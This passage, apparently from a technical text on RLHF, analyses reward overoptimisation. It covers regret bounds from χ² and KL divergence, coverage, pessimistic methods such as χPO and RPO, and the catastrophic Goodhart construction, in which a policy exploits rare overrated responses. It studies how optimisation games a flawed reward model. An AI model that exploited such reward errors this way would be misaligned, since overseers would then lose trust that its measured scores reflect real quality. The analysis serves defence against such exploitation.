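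## What theory guarantees about the error

Gao and colleagues had a gold reward model, so they could see where true reward began to fall. Developers normally know only how well the reward model fits its training data and roughly how far the policy has moved. Several theorems use these two quantities to bound how much true reward a policy can lose, given assumptions about the reward model's errors.

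### How reward errors turn into regret

The theorems compare the fine-tuned policy $\pi$ with a fixed comparison policy $\pi_c$, which may be the best possible policy or simply a good one. The regret is the true reward that $\pi$ gives up relative to $\pi_c$. True reward is learned reward minus reward error, so for a single prompt

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[-e] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\big)$$

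The first term is how much the reward model underrates the comparison policy's responses, and the second is how much it overrates the fine-tuned policy's responses. The bracket compares the two policies' learned rewards, and it is zero or negative if optimisation has found a policy that scores at least as well as $\pi_c$.

In the three-response example, the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.3$ has a regret of 1.75 relative to a policy that always gives B. The reward model scores B correctly, so the first term is zero. It overrates the fine-tuned policy's responses by 3.43 on average, and the bracket subtracts 1.68 from this.

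Underrating a good response also causes regret. Suppose that the reward model scored both B and C at −1. A policy that maximised the learned reward would always give A and lose one point relative to B. The reward model makes no error on A, so the regret comes from underrating B by two points, minus the one point that the bracket subtracts.

A guarantee therefore requires the reward model to be accurate on the distributions of both $\pi_c$ and the fine-tuned policy $\pi$, and its training data may match neither. Accuracy is harder to achieve on the fine-tuned policy's distribution, since optimisation selects $\pi$ partly because of the reward model's mistakes, while the choice of $\pi_c$ does not depend on them.

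With a KL penalty, training does not maximise the learned reward alone, so the bracket can be positive. It is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c \| \pi_0)$, because $\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi_c$ on the penalised objective. For the policy that always gives B, this bound is $2.3\beta$. Subtracting the KL penalty from the true reward of both policies gives the same three terms, with the bracket again at most zero. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this version and writes the two error terms as one average over pairs of responses, one from each policy, which shows that a constant added to every score cancels.

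### A bound from the χ² divergence

To apply what is known about the base policy's responses, we can rewrite an average over $\pi$ as an average over $\pi_0$ in which each response has the weight $\pi/\pi_0$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,e\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]} = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

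The χ² divergence is the average of $(\pi/\pi_0)^2$ over the base policy's responses, minus one. The second factor is the root mean squared error on those responses, and the first is the most that the shift can amplify it. In the three-response example the root mean squared error is 0.126, which gives these bounds for the optimal policies:

| $\beta$ | Amplification factor | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
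|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 6.39 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 27.1 | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The bound is nearly exact at small $\beta$ because the weights are then almost proportional to the errors, and Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when they are exactly proportional. Only C has an error, and at $\beta = 0.3$ it also has nearly all the weight. It is 857 times as common as under the base policy, while B is about as common as before and A is much rarer. The bound is looser at $\beta = 1$, where C is only 17 times as common as under the base policy and most of the amplification factor comes from A and B, which have no error.

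The bound still counts a harmless offset as error, because adding a constant to every score raises the mean squared error. Measuring each error from its average under the base policy removes the offset:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(e)}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this gives 0.084, against an actual difference of 0.064.

The variance is also the quantity that comparisons can control. If two responses come independently from $\pi_0$, the expected square of the difference between their errors is exactly $2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(e)$. Song and colleagues use a result by Chang and colleagues, which limits this expected square after $N$ comparisons to a constant times

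$$\frac{\kappa^2 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions that the model can represent, and $\kappa$ allows for the flatness of the Bradley–Terry curve when one response is much better than the other. For a policy at a fixed χ² divergence, the possible error therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The limit goes to zero as $N$ grows, so it can hold only if one of the representable functions matches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. It gives no protection against the misspecification that Ackermann and colleagues describe.

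### Prompt shift and policy shift

Tang and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz bound as the reward-shift term in their analysis of RLHF. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and measure the shift from the reward model's training distribution, which can be a mixture of responses from several policies. For data such as Stiennon and colleagues', this mixture replaces $\pi_0$ in the formula. The analysis also includes terms for clipping and sampling noise. More prompts or more responses per prompt reduce the sampling noise but do not change the reward-shift term.

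The training distribution may differ from the policy's distribution in its prompts as well as its responses. Let $\rho_{\text{label}}$ be the distribution of prompts in the comparisons and $\rho$ the distribution on which the policy is evaluated. Tang and colleagues show that the amplification factor is at most the product of

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{label}})} \quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{policy}} = \sup_x \sqrt{1+\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)}$$

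Suppose that news articles make up a tenth of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use, with the same mix of articles in both sets. The prompt factor is then 1.67. If the labelled prompts included no news articles, the factor would be infinite and there would be no guarantee. In practice, though, Stiennon and colleagues' reward models performed well under that same change.

The split helps with diagnosis, since the two kinds of shift have different remedies, but it can make the bound much looser because the policy factor comes from the worst prompt. If a policy differs from the base policy on one prompt in a thousand, and behaves like the $\beta = 0.5$ policy there, its true amplification factor is 1.02, while the product is 6.4.

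### A bound from the KL divergence

The training penalty limits KL divergence, so a bound in terms of KL would be more convenient. One exists if large errors are rare enough. The condition is that the error is sub-Gaussian under the base policy: for some number $\sigma$ and every $t$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\exp\big(t\,(e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e])\big)\Big] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

A normal distribution satisfies this with $\sigma$ equal to its standard deviation. The argument behind Aouad and colleagues' limit on the gain in gold reward also works for the error, and it gives

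$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$$

The amount by which the reward model could overrate the fine-tuned policy grows only as the square root of the KL divergence, as does the possible gain in true reward. This guarantee would be strong if $\sigma$ were small.

However, $\sigma$ depends on the tails of the error distribution, and a small mean squared error does not make it small. In the three-response example the error is 4 with probability $p = 0.001$ and otherwise zero. For an error with two possible values, the smallest valid $\sigma$ has an exact formula:

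$$\sigma = 4\sqrt{\frac{1-2p}{2\log((1-p)/p)}} \approx 1.08$$

That is more than eight times the root mean squared error. Adding the base policy's average error of 0.004 gives upper bounds of 0.49, 1.67 and 3.63 for $\beta = 1$, 0.5 and 0.3. Each is looser than the corresponding χ² bound, and at $\beta = 1$ the bound is seven times the actual error.

If C were a million times rarer, the root mean squared error would fall a thousandfold, to about 0.0001, but $\sigma$ would fall only to 0.62. If C were instead a hundred times rarer and its error ten times larger, the mean squared error would stay the same and $\sigma$ would rise to 8.3. A test on the base policy's responses would almost certainly miss C in all these cases.

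Aminian and colleagues use an error measure that makes the same dependence explicit. For a chosen $t$, it is

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(t\,e^2)\big]$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this measure approaches the mean squared error, and as $t$ grows without limit, it approaches the largest squared error on any response. In the example, those limits are 0.016 and 16, and the measure is already 9.1 at $t = 1$ because the exponential gives C so much weight. Their analysis of best-of-$n$ and its smoothed version assumes that the measure is finite and that rewards lie between zero and a known maximum.

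If the largest and smallest errors differ by $b$, then $\sigma$ is at most $b/2$. Developers can therefore satisfy the condition by clipping the learned reward, as long as the true reward is also bounded. The resulting guarantee is modest, because at a KL divergence of 2 nats it equals $b$, a limit that holds for any policy. Heavy-tailed errors have no finite $\sigma$, so the bound does not apply to them.

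### When the penalty is part of the goal

Some theorems measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty, and this changes the result considerably. Let $\pi_{\text{true}}$ be the policy that would be optimal if the learned reward equalled the true reward. The algebra that gave the optimal policy earlier works for any reward, so the regret of any policy on this objective is exactly

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{true}})$$

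Now let $\hat\pi$ be the exact optimum for the learned reward. It is proportional to $\pi_{\text{true}}\exp(e/\beta)$, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{true}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\exp(-e/\beta)\big] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(e)}{2\beta}$$

The approximation holds when the errors are small compared with $\beta$. Halving all the errors then cuts the regret to roughly a quarter, because $\pi_{\text{true}}$ maximizes a smooth objective, and a small step away from it in any direction lowers that objective very little.

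At $\beta = 1$, the exact regret in the three-response example is 0.051. The variance formula gives 0.13 because it is accurate only for small errors, and the error on C is 4. If that error were 0.4, the formula would give 0.000038 and the exact regret would be 0.000033, a much closer match.

Trained policies rarely reach the exact optimum, but the formula can still apply to them. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that any policy is exactly optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, up to a constant for each prompt. If this implicit reward replaces $\hat r$, the error $e$ includes optimisation errors as well as reward model errors.

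If the typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of comparisons $N$, a regret proportional to the error shrinks at the same rate, but a regret proportional to the squared error shrinks as $1/N$. Cutting the regret tenfold would then take ten times as many comparisons in the squared case, instead of a hundred times as many. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved a rate of this faster kind in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*.

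The faster rate has two drawbacks. First, the variance is an average over the fine-tuned policy's responses, so distribution shift still matters, and dividing by $\beta$ makes the result weakest when $\beta$ is small and the policy can move furthest from the base policy. Second, regret is now measured against $\pi_{\text{true}}$, which the penalty keeps close to a base policy that mostly gives A. At $\beta = 1$, $\pi_{\text{true}}$ has a true reward of only 0.23. The fine-tuned policy's regret relative to $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is small, at 0.051. If the penalty is left out of the comparison, the same fine-tuned policy scores 0.79 lower than always giving B.

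### Which policies the data must cover

The amplification factor depends on how well the training distribution covers a policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define a policy's coverage coefficient as

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

This is the quantity under the first square root in the χ² bound. In the example, it is 1 for the base policy, 10.1 for the policy that always gives B, and 1,000 for the policy that always gives C.

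In an all-policy guarantee, the number of comparisons needed depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training might produce. In a single-policy guarantee, it depends only on the coefficient of the comparison policy. To compete with the policy that always gives B, the relevant coefficient is 1,000 for the all-policy guarantee and about 10 for the single-policy guarantee.

Simply maximising the learned reward generally gives only the all-policy guarantee, because we cannot rule out in advance that training will end at C. A single-policy guarantee usually requires pessimism, which means scoring each response by a low estimate of its reward. If this estimate never exceeds the true reward, no response is overrated, so the term $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$ in the regret cannot be positive for any policy. We then only need to bound how much the estimate underrates the comparison policy's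 responses, which does not depend on the fine-tuned policy's distribution.

Such a guarantee holds for every comparison policy at once, including the base policy $\pi_0$. Huang and colleagues note that a pessimistic policy is therefore never much worse than $\pi_0$, even if the data covers no better policy.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the difference can be decisive. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its counterexample has four responses and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. No response has the third feature, so the learned reward depends only on the fitted weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

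| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $\theta_1$ |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | $\theta_2$ |

All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. Those two responses differ only in the second feature, so the comparisons determine $\theta_2$ more accurately as $n$ grows. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about $\theta_1$. Response 2 is one point worse than response 3, but the labeller prefers it with probability 27%.

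When that happens, the maximum-likelihood fit makes $\theta_1$ positive. Response 1 then outscores response 4, and response 2 outscores response 3. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response therefore gives response 1 or 2, whose true reward is at least one point lower than that of response 4. Increasing $n$ does not help, since it only adds comparisons between responses 1 and 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

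The pessimistic method scores each policy by its lowest value under any weights reasonably compatible with the data. With high probability the true weights are among these, so responses 1 and 2 score no better than −0.9 and −1. Response 3 scores exactly zero. The method therefore picks response 3 or 4, and its regret is at most 0.1 even before there is enough data to identify response 4 as the better one. In general its regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor for problems with the same coverage.

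Response 4 never appears in the comparisons, so a policy that always gives it has an infinite coverage coefficient by Huang and colleagues' definition. The pessimistic method can still value response 4 correctly because its features equal the difference between those of responses 1 and 2. Coverage measured by features can therefore be much better than coverage measured by probabilities, if the reward model uses the right features.

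The policy in the counterexample has no KL penalty, so the result is a case against optimising a reward model without restraint. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty used by Ouyang and colleagues is a practical form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues disagree, arguing that KL divergence measures uncertainty too weakly for this purpose, and propose a penalty based on the χ² divergence.

### Why sampling from the policy needs weaker coverage

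DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty are meant to reach the same optimal policy, but Song and colleagues show that they require different coverage. DPO requires global coverage, which means that for some finite $C$, no policy can make any response more than $C$ times as probable as it is under $\pi_0$. RLHF requires such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of $\pi_0$.

An example shows why DPO needs more. The base policy gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. Both responses have a true reward of zero and $\beta = 1$, so the optimal policy is the base policy. Another policy gives each of the first two responses 45.2% of the time and the third 9.5% of the time. Its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, is −0.1 on the first two, so the reward is accurate to within 0.1 on everything the base policy can produce. But the policy's KL divergence from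 the base policy is infinite, because the base policy never gives the third response.

Both of this policy's implicit rewards are wrong by the same amount, so it has the same DPO loss as the optimal policy, much as in Rafailov and colleagues' example. But RLHF samples from the current policy, so it would soon produce the third response and subtract a very large penalty for it.

Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the base probability of the third response were one in $10^{20}$, the divergence would be about 4.1 nats, but nearly a tenth of the policy's output would still be text that nobody had judged. Song and colleagues show that such a policy can have an accurate implicit reward, but they don't show that DPO training will usually find such a policy.

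For RLHF, the penalty itself keeps the policy within a known distance. The optimal policy does at least as well as $\pi_0$ on the penalised objective, and $\pi_0$ has no penalty, so

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_0) \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r] \le 2R'$$

if the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The regret on the penalised objective is then at most a constant times $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error on the base policy's responses and $C_{\text{local}}$ is the largest value of $\pi/\pi_0$ for any policy within $2R'/\beta$ nats. The proof assumes exact optimisation. Its other main assumption, a bounded learned reward, is realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise the scores. DPO has no equivalent limit, since $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ can be arbitrarily large.

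The local constant cannot exceed the global one, but it may not be much smaller. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, $R'$ is 3 and the theorem allows up to 6 nats. A policy within that distance can produce C 91% of the time, about 910 times as often as the base policy does and close to the global limit of 1,000. The optimal policy produces C only 17 times as often as the base policy, at a divergence of 0.10 nats, so the theorem is very conservative here. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can grow exponentially with the permitted KL.

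To test whether DPO controls the divergence in practice, they also fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO alone and HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. The average divergence was 44.9 nats with DPO and 27.1 with HyPO for the smaller model, and 69.0 and 49.0 for the larger one. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's summaries to the references 42% of the time with DPO and 46% with HyPO, and the larger model's 44% and 51% of the time. These results agree with the theory's account of DPO, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding responses that the data did not cover.

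### Estimating the constants for a language model

The KL divergence is the easiest quantity in these bounds to estimate, because it needs only samples and the two models' log-probabilities. The χ² divergence uses the same log-probabilities but is far harder to estimate, because it depends on the average of $\pi/\pi_0$ rather than of its logarithm, and a few extreme responses can dominate that average.

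Stiennon and colleagues' policy was 18 nats from its base. If all its responses answered one prompt, the average of $\pi/\pi_0$ over them would be at least $e^{18}$, by Jensen's inequality. The amplification factor is the square root of that average, so it would be at least $e^9$, or about 8,100. Even a root mean squared error of 0.01 would then allow an average error of 81 points.

That minimum applies only if every response has the same log-ratio. If the log-ratios followed a normal distribution with a mean of 18, their variance would have to be 36 for the base probabilities to add up to one. The amplification factor would then be about 66 million. Most of it would come from responses with log-ratios near 54, which is six standard deviations above the mean. Only about one sample in a billion is that extreme, so an estimate from a few thousand samples would miss these responses and be far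 too low.

The mean squared error on the base policy's responses is also difficult to obtain. Tang and colleagues note that developers typically cannot measure it directly from pairwise labels, since nobody observes the true reward. Held-out comparisons can indicate roughly how well the reward model predicts preferences on common responses, but $\sigma$ depends on the rarest errors, and no practical number of samples would contain them. Developers can replace $\sigma$ with half the range of the error, but the bound then becomes uninformative beyond 2 nats.

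Zhu and colleagues' guarantee has constants that are easier to calculate, but they are large. The uncertainty in the fitted weights scales as $\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the largest possible gap between two rewards. For a gap of 4, $1/\gamma$ is about 57. A reward model with 4,096 features and the roughly 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used would then have an uncertainty of about 14, several times the largest possible gap, before including the coverage term and an unspecified constant. Language models also adjust their features during reward training, so their rewards are not linear in fixed features. For such rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the fitted parameters includes a term that remains however much data there is.

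The variance formula has no coverage constants because it uses the errors on the fine-tuned policy's responses. Estimating that variance requires new judgements of those responses. Developers who collect these judgements can also compare the fine-tuned policy's responses with the base policy's and estimate the change in true reward directly.

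## When a small KL divergence does not keep the error small

Suppose that a policy copies the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular response, whose base probability is $10^{-12}$. Its KL divergence from the base policy is

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-12}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

If fine-tuning raises a response's probability from $10^{-12}$ to 0.01, the response becomes ten billion times more common. The χ² divergence is then about $0.01^2 / 10^{-12} = 10^8$, because it grows with that ratio. The response adds only about 0.23 to the KL divergence, which uses the logarithm of the ratio, 23, and weights it by 1%.

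If the reward model overrates this response by 1,000 points, the shift adds 10 to the policy's average learned reward. At $\beta = 1$, the KL penalty offsets only 0.22 of that. A test on the base policy's responses would not reveal this error, because the root mean squared error there is only 0.001. The χ² bound on the error covers this case because it multiplies 0.001 by an amplification factor of 10,000, which allows an average error of 10.

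The example works only because the error is enormous. If the reward model overrated the response by 4 points, as it does with C in the three-response example, the shift would add only 0.04. The harm a policy can do at a small KL divergence therefore depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{ax}\,P(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $a > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

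Their construction starts from the learned rewards of the base policy's responses, shifted to average zero. Choose a gain $c$ and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$. Scale up the probabilities of all responses that score above $t$ until they total $c/t$, and scale down the rest to compensate. The responses above the threshold score more than $t$ on average, so for large $t$ the policy's average learned reward is about $c$ or higher. The cost is roughly

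$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X > t)}$$

With an exponential tail, $\log(1/P(X>t))$ grows in proportion to $t$. This cancels the factor of $1/t$, so the KL divergence needed levels off near $c$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The table compares two tails for a gain of about 10 points or more.

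| Threshold $t$ | New probability of scoring above $t$ | KL if $P(X>t) = t^{-3}$ | KL if $P(X>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 9.99 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, all of this gain in learned reward is error, because a second theorem shows that the average true reward approaches the base policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The policy in the construction is neither better nor worse than the base policy, despite its very high learned reward. Increasing $\beta$ does not help, because the penalised objective has no upper limit at any value of $\beta$.

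A language model chooses one token at a time, so the researchers also had to show that a next-token policy can produce the reweighted distribution. It can because each partial text has only one possible history and the reward depends only on the finished text. The policy gives each token its probability of coming next under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far. Reweighting preserves the relative probabilities among responses above the threshold and among those below it, so it adds no divergence beyond the amount in the formula.

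Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. Recall that the optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the error is independent of the true reward under the base policy, the last factor favours good and bad responses equally, so the average true reward is the same as with a perfect reward model at the same $\beta$. This holds only if the average of $\exp(e/\beta)$ is finite, which it never is for heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero.

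Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 on responses whose true reward is between -1 and 1, and is zero on all others. At every value of the true reward, the error is light-tailed and averages zero. But the highest scores belong almost entirely to mediocre responses, so a policy that accepts only responses with those scores has an average true reward near zero. The three-response example also violates independence, because its only error falls on its worst response.

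To see which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and raise the average learned reward by only 0.026, whereas the policy in the opening example gained 10 points with a divergence of 0.22 nats.

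This evidence is reassuring but limited. The tests measured the tail of the learned reward, since nobody knows the true reward. The learned reward could be light-tailed despite heavy-tailed errors only if the true reward cancelled them, which is unlikely. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. And light tails don't explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to errors that depend on the true reward.

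Developers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by clipping the learned reward to a fixed range. If scores must lie between −5 and 5, a response given 1% of the time can raise the average score by at most 0.1. Clipping is harmful when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both received the minimum reward.

Training may also never find these policies. Stiennon and colleagues' million episodes would almost certainly not include a response with a probability of $10^{-12}$, so reinforcement learning could reach it only through more common responses that also score well. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these low-KL policies are only some of those with high learned reward, and they think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target,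 as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under such training, once the learned reward is large, making a rare exploit more extreme may raise it more easily than improving ordinary responses would.

### Penalising χ² divergence instead

Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty even when rewards lie within a fixed range. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean squared error on the base policy's responses. By the χ² bound, the average error on another policy's responses can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, so a pessimistic objective should subtract at least that much. A penalty of $\beta\chi^2$ nearly does so for every policy at once:

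$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2} - \beta\chi^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

The right side does not depend on the policy, so the error not covered by the penalty stays small however far training moves the policy. A KL penalty does not guarantee this, because the χ² divergence can be far larger than the KL divergence, as in the opening example.

In practice they combine both penalties, adding half the χ² divergence to the KL divergence. The optimal policy then satisfies

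$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When a response has become much more common, the ratio is far larger than its logarithm, so it grows roughly in proportion to the learned reward. Under a KL penalty alone, it grows exponentially. If rewards span a range $R$, the ratio is at most about $1 + R/\beta$ under the combined penalty, up to a constant factor, and can reach about $\exp(R/\beta)$ under the KL penalty. For $R = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these are 31 and $10^{13}$.

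The difference is dramatic in the three-response example, where B is the good response and C the overrated one.

| $\beta$ | C, KL penalty | True reward, KL penalty | B, combined penalty | C, combined penalty | True reward, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.21 | 14.7% | 0.3% | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 85.7% | −0.75 | 28.1% | 0.8% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −1.00 | 70.5% | 2.6% | 0.68 |
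| 0.06 | 100% | −1.00 | 95.1% | 4.1% | 0.91 |

True reward peaks at about 0.91 under the combined penalty, compared with 0.25 under the KL penalty. The policy in the last row is 2.3 nats from the base policy, much further than the 0.4 nats at which the KL-penalised policy does best. The larger divergence is safe because it comes from producing B more often, and the base policy already produces B a tenth of the time.

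The example makes the χ² penalty look more effective than it is, because the overrated response, C, is 99 times rarer than the good one. If the best response were as rare as C, the penalty would limit both equally. A penalty based only on probabilities cannot distinguish a rare good response from an equally rare overrated one.

The combined penalty also leads to a simple change to DPO. Huang and colleagues replace DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, with

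$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)$$

and clip the difference between the two responses' rewards in each comparison. They call the method χPO. It needs the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then the policy's probabilities no longer determine the learned reward.

For χPO they prove a single-policy guarantee. With $n$ comparisons, a comparison policy $\pi_c$ and a suitable $\beta$, the regret is at most a constant times

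$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_c}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $C^{\pi_c}$ is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model can represent. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, this one does not assume a reward that is linear in known features.

The new guarantee still requires some available policy to be exactly optimal for the true reward under the combined penalty, so it does not cover misspecification. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi_c}$, and the researchers say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data. Using a single $\beta$ for every comparison policy gives a weaker guarantee, with $C^{\pi_c}$ outside the square root.

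They also construct a problem on which DPO does badly. Half the time, the base policy gives a safe response worth half a point. Two other responses, one worth a full point and one worth nothing, are so rare that $n$ comparisons may well include neither. If the reward model then confuses the two, DPO with $\beta = 1/(2\log n)$ produces the worthless response as often as the safe one. A larger $\beta$ would help here, but they extend the problem so that DPO fails at every $\beta$, while χPO can still do about as well as the safe response.

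Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summary comparisons. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries against a baseline, and each win rate below is the average of three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
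| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is its tolerance of bad settings, which is useful when developers cannot see true reward during training. Part of that advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a χ² term to the KL term at the same $\beta$, and its policies stayed closer to the base policy. The experiment did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence, so it does not separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of its form.

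### Adding a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed another form of pessimism in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. In their theoretical method, an adversary sees the policy and then chooses a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy's responses a low score. The adversary has little room to lower the score where the comparisons determine the reward, because the fit would get worse, but it can lower the score freely where they provide no evidence. The best policy against such an adversary therefore avoids responses that the comparisons do not support.

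Under some conditions, the problem is equivalent to minimising the DPO loss plus a supervised loss that trains the model to imitate responses the data covers well. Developers can use the preferred responses in the comparisons as the ones to imitate, so the combined method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), is almost as easy to run as DPO.

On its own, DPO can shift probability to a response that nobody has judged, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example. Liu and colleagues illustrate how the supervised loss prevents this, using three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which a is preferred to b. Any policy that never gives b minimises the DPO loss, even one that splits its responses equally between a and c. The supervised loss falls as a becomes more likely, so adding it makes the best policy always give a. The KL penalty built into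 DPO does not prevent the shift to c, because $\beta$ affects only the size of the update from each comparison, not its direction.

Their guarantee, like the one for χPO, depends on how well the data covers the comparison policy. They also reported better results than DPO in two published training set-ups for the Zephyr chat models.

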